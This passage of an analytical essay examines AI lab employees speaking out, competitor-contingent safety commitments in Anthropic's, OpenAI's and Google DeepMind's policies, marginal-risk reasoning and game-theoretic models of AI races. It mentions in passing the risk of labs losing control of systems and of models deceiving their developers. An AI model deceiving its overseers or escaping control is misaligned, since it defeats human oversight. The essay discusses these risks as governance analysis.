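Employees are not in a good position to judge this gap. Lambert says that people at frontier labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" and can lose touch with how outsiders see AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that a high-minded plan to race ahead and be careful later depends on the same assumption as an openly domineering one, that "we are the good guys". Anyone who wants to spare a lab from criticism because it is careful should be able to name practices that its rivals lack, and say whether the lab is failing to follow those same practices.

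Public criticism of a lab can prompt reactions that strengthen or weaken the case for making it. Criticism of one lab may lead to a law that binds all labs. But if critics mainly attack companies for breaking their promises, companies may learn to promise less, and a lab that never promised anything would escape most of the criticism.

A critic can avoid helping a worse lab by criticising that lab too, as Coxon did, or by giving a competitor credit for what it does better. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They were pressing their own employers to match a rival's standard, which may be one reason OpenAI claimed that its own agreement had similar limits.

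### Speaking together

A joint statement can solve the volunteer's dilemma, because nobody has to speak alone and each signatory risks less as the list grows. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by lab employees, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

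Anthropic is very unlikely to punish someone for signing the same statement as its chief executive. But the statement was safe to sign partly because it was mild. The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary. They didn't say that it was already necessary or that any employer had behaved badly. In 2025 a safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly ask for the whole industry, including themselves, to be shut down. Over a thousand people signed the statement, but that doesn't show the researcher was wrong, because they were making a much weaker request.

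For a more critical statement, the organisers could keep the names secret until a set number of people had signed, like a conditional promise to resign. This works for opinions that many people share, but it doesn't help someone who is the only witness to a particular failure.

### The argument over past silence

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Bagiński and Buteau, 2025) argues that many people who join labs to work on safety consider the race unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI, and it urges them to say so publicly. Some lab employees replied that they did support a ban or pause. Others opposed one because they thought it was politically impossible, would be badly implemented, or would deprive people of AI's benefits. The criticism therefore applies only to people who wanted a ban or pause and kept quiet.

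The argument became more heated in late 2026. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) wrote that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for the race to continue. After ChatGPT drew public attention, a pause seemed more achievable, and he thinks they were right to put more effort into it. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that careful companies should stop and their worried employees should quit, whatever competitors do. Alexander still wants people to work for a global pause, but he objects to giving up the chance that careful companies could use a lead to make AI safer if no pause comes.

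Others think the movement was too wary of the public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety excluded the public by design for years and often put access to executives and policymakers ahead of broader engagement. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says some people treat the public like a "wild and crazy god" that would be dangerous to wake. Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and that stopping too little is a far bigger risk than stopping too much.

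Alexander's explanation is reasonable for the years when hardly anyone outside the field would have listened. But it is also partly circular. If politicians assume the race must be safe because the people running it seem calm, then those people's silence about wanting a pause helps keep one unlikely, and the low chance of a pause was their reason for staying silent.

Speaking earlier might not have worked. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, but no major lab paused. Few signatories worked at frontier labs, though, so this is weak evidence about what lab employees could have achieved.

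Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's case supports this if the aim is attention, but Sharma's case attracted much less of it. A more modest conclusion is that nobody could tell beforehand which warning would succeed. This uncertainty supports more people speaking out when they have little to lose, but it is a poor reason for anyone to sacrifice a uniquely useful position.

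### When speaking won't change anything

Suppose an employee is sure that criticising the lab would make no difference, because everyone who might act has already heard the criticism and ignored it. On a purely consequentialist view, the employee has no reason to speak and should stay silent if speaking has any downside.

The philosopher Thomas Hill questioned this in *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979). We often admire people who denounce a grave injustice they can't prevent, such as someone living under the Nazis who openly condemned the persecution of the Jews. Hill argued that protest can have a point even when it achieves nothing. By protesting, a person dissociates themselves from those doing wrong and sides with the victims, and a good person can value this for its own sake.

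Replaceability can't weaken this reason, because other people can publicise a lab's failings in your place but can't dissociate you from them. It also applies more strongly to employees than to outsiders, because a lab may point to the safety researchers on its staff as evidence that it is acting responsibly. If those researchers think it isn't, their silence helps to mislead people.

Glover would probably see a danger of self-absorption here, as he did in the Solzhenitsyn principle. If speaking out would remove a researcher's chance to stop a dangerous release, the people that release might harm would presumably prefer the researcher to stay quiet. Hill's reason matters most when little depends on the researcher's access, or when the researcher has already decided to leave. It is also less convincing from someone who publicly condemns the race while working to speed it up.

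## Writing safety rules that depend on what competitors do

A company can build a replaceability argument into its safety policy by making a competitor-contingent commitment, which is a promise to take a precaution only if its rivals behave in a stated way. Anthropic has adopted several of these commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written related exceptions into their policies. The exact wording determines what a company does when nobody is sure how careful its rivals are.

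### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place, or pause if it couldn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the original "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless Anthropic had adequate safeguards.

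The early versions of Anthropic's policy hardly mentioned competitors. The 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote with a much weaker condition. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

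In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the precautions it plans to take regardless of what others do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

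The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive couldn't bypass the controls. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, record all critical development work, test its models for dangerous goals and publish the results. These steps are useful, but a company could take all of them, get alarming results and keep training.

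Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping model training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the no-difference form of the argument. The policy uses the someone-worse form when it says that a pause could leave the world less safe. Version 3.0 does not estimate the substitution rate, the replacement lag or the quality gap on which these arguments depend.

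Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but these results were not enough to show that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards that the old policy would eventually have required might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The think tank RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

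Without the replaceability argument about competitors, none of this would justify Anthropic going ahead. If a company can't make a model safe, the obvious response is not to build it, which is what the old policy required.

Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The safeguards it had actually needed by then, mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons, had proved feasible for one company at a reasonable cost. So it gave up the promise because of a forecast. Changing a rule before a crisis does have some advantages over changing it during one. But the October 2024 footnote already covered the feared situation, with a different burden of proof. Under the footnote, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could show that a rival was dangerously careless, so it had to wait when the evidence was unclear. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only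 if it can show that its rivals are careful or far behind, so unclear evidence now allows it to continue.

### The case that Appendix A leaves out

Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of this table describes a situation the appendix doesn't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
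| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and careless, or nobody can tell how careful they are | Nothing specific |

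The promise does not cover the situation in which it would matter most, which is also the situation people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

The second promise is easy to escape because it binds Anthropic only if there is strong evidence that every close competitor can make a strong argument for safety. One competitor that can't is enough to release Anthropic, however careful the others are. If there are four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make such an argument, the chance that all four can is only about 41%.

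Keeping the promise to delay when in the lead also uses up the lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead, the promise lapses after about three months of waiting, even if Anthropic has made no progress on the safety problem. The delay may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that the model is safe by the end.

This may soon matter. The appendix applies to highly capable models, which Anthropic now defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If one of those models is imminent, the first half of the first situation holds. The second half probably doesn't, since Dario Amodei said that month that American frontier companies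 are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless every close rival can also make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will be in the situation that its appendix leaves open. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which models it meant or when it expected them, and it says it is still working out the implications.

### Changes since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes the same three situations and still says that the feared one has not arisen. Anthropic's policy page listed this version as current on 2 December.

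In April Anthropic added a statement that it may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it has since delayed its next model to January. So the company can be more careful than its rules require, but outsiders can't count on it to be.

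A later update that month gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can now demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

The definition of the threshold has changed more. In version 3.0, AI would cross it once it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing overall, even if AI tools were making it far faster than it would have been without them. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

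That is a sensible reason, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the July change also makes the threshold harder to cross. When a company can redefine the trigger for its own promises twice in under five months, outsiders have to trust its motives as well as what it measures.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has an exception that resembles Anthropic's old footnote. The framework normally requires OpenAI to have certain safeguards in place before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. If another developer builds or releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce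 the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's rule is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite because OpenAI keeps its ordinary requirements until a rival does something specific. A public release is also fairly easy to confirm. It is much harder to establish whether a rival has secretly developed a model and how well it guards that model. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

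Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It says that some precautions achieve much less for society if only one company takes them, and that the company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. No particular event triggers this exception. To tell whether Google DeepMind was using it, an outsider would have to ask which companies count and how similar their precautions have to be.

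Anthropic's current policy has the most demanding procedure for using such an argument. If the company decides that AI is imposing a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk other companies already create.

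### Small steps that add up

All three policies rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from other models and sources already available. Kaplan used the same idea when he told TIME that it made no sense to drop out if others were going ahead and Anthropic was not adding to the risk.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and five developers each release a model that adds 2 percentage points.

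| Developer | Risk before | Risk after | Increase relative to the existing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| C | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| D | 16% | 18% | 13% |
| E | 18% | 20% | 11% |

Each developer can truthfully call its own step small, but together they have doubled the risk. The steps also look smaller as the danger grows, because each developer compares the risk its model adds with a level of risk that earlier models have already raised.

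Rules that depend on what competitors do can let the least careful companies set the standard. Suppose five developers each have a policy against raising the existing risk by more than 15%. The risk starts at 10%, and each release adds two percentage points. At first, none of them may release a model, because going from 10% to 12% is a 20% increase. But if developers A and B ignore their policies, the risk rises to 14%, and the other three can then release their models without breaking their own rules.

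The remedy is to measure risk from a fixed starting point and limit the total increase. If society would tolerate a rise from 10% to 12%, the five developers have 2 percentage points to share, or 0.4 each. No company can impose that limit on the others, which is one reason marginal risk is a poor substitute for regulation.

A developer can also raise its own baseline. If it compares each new model with the best models already on the market, including its own previous one, every release may look like a small step. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of version 3.0, told TIME he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

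In this example each developer adds 2 points, so *s* is zero and nobody is replaceable. The mistake is to treat a small share as no share, as Glover's bandits did with their beans. But the models might be substitutes, as in the case of the ten developers. Suppose all five models would give terrorists the same help with a weapon, so that any one of them by itself would raise the risk from 10% to 20%. If each developer is sure that another will release its model, all five can say that their marginal risk is zero.

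Which case applies depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will probably use the least protected model that is good enough, so a strict safeguard on one model may achieve little if an equally capable one is free to download. With loss of control, each developer adds its own risk. If two developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. The second developer adds 4.75 percentage points, nearly the full 5, so it can excuse almost none of its risk by pointing to the first developer's carelessness.

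A rule should therefore say which precautions a company may relax in response to a rival's behaviour. A company might reasonably stop refusing questions that any free chatbot answers, but it would have no such reason to stop checking whether its own models are deceiving it. OpenAI's exception covers AI that can improve itself as well as biological and cyber risks. The exception's condition about overall risk should prevent most misuse if OpenAI applies it honestly.

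### Broken promise or honest correction?

TIME reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge, and many critics saw the rewrite the same way. The company had used the pledge to recruit staff and to persuade governments that it could be trusted, then withdrew the pledge as its models approached the old thresholds. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it.

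Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the rewrite, defended it in an essay on LessWrong. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He said the company had never committed to pausing alone under all circumstances. But he accepted that people could easily have thought it had, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

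The October 2024 footnote supports Karnofsky. It also makes version 3.0 slightly misleading when it says that the previous policy took no account of what other developers did. But the company described a public commitment in its opening paragraph and put the exception in a footnote, so people had good reason to take the commitment at face value.

Defenders also argue that a promise the company would break under pressure is worse than no promise, because governments might rely on it and fail to prepare. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose. This is a good argument against pretending, but it doesn't show that the company had to reverse the burden of proof. Anthropic could have admitted that it might not pause and still made pausing the default.

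The effect on other companies could matter more than whether Anthropic broke its word. If its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, a looser policy may encourage them to loosen theirs. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk, because it claims credit for influencing them the first time.

A company can use a conditional promise to reassure rivals that restraint won't put them at a disadvantage. Suppose, though, that every company promises to be careful only once it has strong evidence that all the others are. If they all start out careful, they have a reason to stay that way, but if they start out careless, each can keep its promise forever without changing anything. To change that, a company has to take a precaution before seeing it elsewhere, or an outsider has to get them all to start together.

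### What would make such a rule sound

A sound rule for when a company may drop a safeguard needs a trigger that people outside the company can check. "A competitor has released a model that passes this test, without this safeguard" is a fairly good trigger, but "Competitors are moving ahead recklessly" is a bad one, because somebody in a race will nearly always think it is true. The rule should also specify when the exception ends, so that the company restores the safeguard if the competitor fixes or withdraws its model.

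Triggers that depend on private development are harder to verify. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, by 龙, quotes a June 2026 Anthropic essay that says training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. The essay also says that cheating on a pause is very tempting, because whoever secretly continues may gain the lead. That temptation also makes it easy for a company to wrongly suspect a rival of cheating.

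An outside judge would weaken the unilateralist's curse here. If five careful developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has become careless, the chance that at least one relaxes its safeguards by mistake is 67%. The others would then have a real careless rival to cite as a reason to relax theirs. If all five relied on a single judge with the same error rate, the chance of a false alarm would be 20%.

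METR's work with Anthropic gives some idea of what a judge could do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public report had said progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

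Few outsiders could have found this out, since METR needed access to private data. METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Zinner adds that the public can't see some of the forecasts that would help it judge Anthropic's later decision. METR also had no power to enforce its opinion. To judge a rule that depends on competitors, somebody would have to inspect the competitors too.

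In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. The laws would also put independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. He also wants speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and rules on the pace of frontier development generally. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

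Support for binding rules, like willingness to join a verified halt, is a good test of whether a company means what it says about competitors. But the details of the law matter. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but only the infeasibility has to do with competitors. He also opposes a halt partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he thinks it can be built safely. A company that relies on a competitor clause should therefore name the law or agreement that would make it give up the clause, and say which of its plans it would continue anyway.

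## Building first so that someone worse does not

A competitor clause gives a company a reason to keep building. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic used a similar argument for starting their companies, which was that somebody was going to build powerful AI, so it had better be somebody careful. They had more to prove than an engineer who makes the same argument about taking a job, because the engineer takes the place of the next candidate, while a new lab leaves all the existing labs in place.

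### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and a month later he proposed that its mission be to create the first general AI, with safety as a first-class requirement. OpenAI opened that December. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

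Altman had fair reason to think that s was close to 1 in the long run. Google had bought DeepMind the year before and employed many of the best researchers. But he doesn't mention a lag in the email. Suppose Google alone would have built dangerous AI in 2040, and competition from a new lab brings that forward to 2032. The founders would be right that AI was coming, but their lab would still leave everyone else with eight fewer years to prepare.

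The quality gap was mostly about who would control the technology, and it depended on a few people. In September 2017, less than two years after OpenAI was founded, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that the lab existed to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind, might create one, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk enough control to do the same.

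OpenAI's 2018 charter included one commitment that fits well with building first to keep out someone worse. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. A founder who builds only to keep out someone worse should be happy to lose to such a project. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and a company can always find something wrong with a rival. A founder who makes this argument should be able to name a competitor they would be content to lose to.

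### Anthropic's case for existing

In November 2026, Amodei restated why Anthropic was founded. He had believed that if the company built AI carefully, the overall risk would be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. He expected other companies to adopt its safety techniques. He also expected its good practices to attract talented people, which would force rivals to match those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

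This argument differs from Altman's in that it depends on other companies responding well to what Anthropic does, and it could succeed even if Anthropic never displaced a competitor. Amodei gives an example. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

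Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but at least one critic accepts part of the claim. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that this is a bad trade if the top is still far from safe enough. Amodei also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, the case for Anthropic existing is stronger than the case for it being first, because the extra acceleration from taking the lead counts against the extra influence.

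Anthropic's supporters often defend it with the argument that Amodei disowns. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley describes the company's aim as developing AI safely before someone else does it unsafely. He supposes that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Anthropic would then lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

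On those figures, the risk is 20% if Anthropic finishes first and 40% if a rival does, so Anthropic lowers the risk by 20 percentage points only if it wins. Suppose it races against two rivals and all three have equal chances. The risk is then a third of 20% plus two-thirds of 40%, or about 33%, which is about seven points lower than if Anthropic had stayed out. If the extra competition also makes the rivals hurry, and their risk rises from 40% to 50%, the total is back at 40% and Anthropic's presence has not reduced the risk.

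### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company says it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

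Six to nine months later, another company did what Anthropic had declined to do. Anthropic probably gave up a chance to lead the consumer market, but its decision may have delayed the start of the public race by those months.

Anthropic's restraint may also have been partly self-defeating. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot hastened the release that its caution was meant to delay.

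Rivals reacted quickly to ChatGPT. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later the paper reported that Google planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up its reviews. Google announced its own chatbot on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched one in its Bing search engine the next day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

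Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had kept it from general release. OpenAI's founders had worried about Google, but on this point Google was more careful than OpenAI until OpenAI's product gave it a reason to stop. The product therefore induced a large response in the wrong direction, although Christiano and Habryka's estimates suggest that this response may have brought powerful AI closer by only weeks or months.

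### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) models how competition affects caution. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution x, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − x wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − x.

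A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the win is safe, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

How careful the teams are in equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each chooses x = μ/(ne).
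- If each team knows only its own, it chooses x = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses x = (its lead over the second team)/e.

In each case x stops at 1. The third rule is the easiest to follow. The leader wants to be as careful as possible, but if it slows down too much, the second team will find it worthwhile to drop some precautions and overtake it. A leader with a small lead can therefore take only limited precautions.

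Suppose a rival's safe win is worth half as much to you as your own (e = 0.5), and the most capable team's advantage over the least capable is no more than a team could gain by abandoning all precautions (μ = 1). The formulas then give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
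| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every case compared. A founder who starts a third team because the existing two seem careless therefore makes all three less careful. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking few precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind is afraid to slow down.

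More teams can instead lower the risk when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. If μ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. With more teams, at least one is more likely to be capable enough to win without cutting corners.

Enmity is the part of the model closest to the someone-worse form. If e rises from 0.5 to 1 in the two-team race, the risk goes from 0% to 50% when nobody knows anything, and to 67% in the other two columns. Persuading your staff that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe is a good way to make them work fast, but in this model that belief also makes them careless, and it can do so even if it is false.

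The model assumes that all the teams fear disaster equally and estimate the risk correctly, so it leaves out the possibility that one team is inherently more careful than the others. It also assumes that only one team can win and that the teams can't agree to stop. It therefore doesn't refute the argument for building first when a founder really is more careful than the competition, but it does give that founder a reason to doubt that the extra care would last in a close race.

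Some experimental evidence supports that doubt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players toward the unsafe choice. A game is weak evidence about a company with lawyers and a safety team, but a lab that is careful while it leads may become less careful if it falls behind.

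Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a newer model that includes the number of labs. Three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capabilities research. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not offer as a forecast. If one common rule set the pace for all three labs, it would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

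With two labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Gan's calculation keeps the total danger the same for a given pace, so the difference comes only from the labs' decision to race harder. Adding a third lab raises the model's measure of accumulated danger by about 84%. To offset that, a careful newcomer would have to inspire safety measures that cut the danger at all three labs by about 45%. The figures depend on invented inputs, but they give some idea of how much a Race to the Top might have to achieve.

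Safety requirements alone don't stop the race in Gan's model. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, and the labs give up some of the added safety to race faster. In September 2026 five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

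Gan also finds that rivals don't necessarily slow down when one lab does. With three labs and the standard assumptions, a small act of restraint by one lab has no effect on the others, while a large one makes them slow down too, but by less. With more labs, or a smaller prize for winning, the others may speed up.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that labs adopt common limits based on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's. Many people now want this kind of openness, but the 2016 result about information seems to count against it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each lab would see how close the other is and cut its precautions accordingly. However, labs in that model can't make agreements, and Pachocki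 and Kaplan want the figures to support one. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Loss curves are therefore more likely to help if the labs attach a limit to them. Until then, the exchange is still an example of one lab's openness leading another to follow, though it required little sacrifice.

### The German bomb

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had good reason to fear a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Germany had seized the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and the German programme shrank to research on reactors. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, began in earnest later that year. For almost the whole project, its scientists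 were trying to build a bomb before Germany did, though Germany was no longer trying to build one.

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had kept quiet about neutrons in 1939, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled thinking that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Towards the end of the year James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve.

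American investigators had reached the same conclusion in November, when they captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Hardly anyone else left the project. Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to wait until after the test to debate the bomb's use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

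Some of these reasons for staying were serious, especially the war with Japan, but these scientists had joined because of Germany. By late 1944 the project had enough momentum to continue without that reason. Rotblat's departure made no difference to the bomb. It also sent no signal, because he and Chadwick agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland.

AI companies know more about their rivals than the Allies knew about Germany. Anyone can download the best Chinese models and test them. It is much harder to find out whether a rival intends to build superintelligence, how carefully it would do so, and whether it would stop if others did. Companies need to check their beliefs about these questions regularly. A company that races because of a particular opponent could write down in advance who that opponent is, what evidence would show that it had slowed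 down or become more careful, and what the company would do if it got that evidence.

### China

OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. China is now the rival that American companies mention most often. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that declining to build AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He repeats in his second essay that authoritarian states must not build it first.

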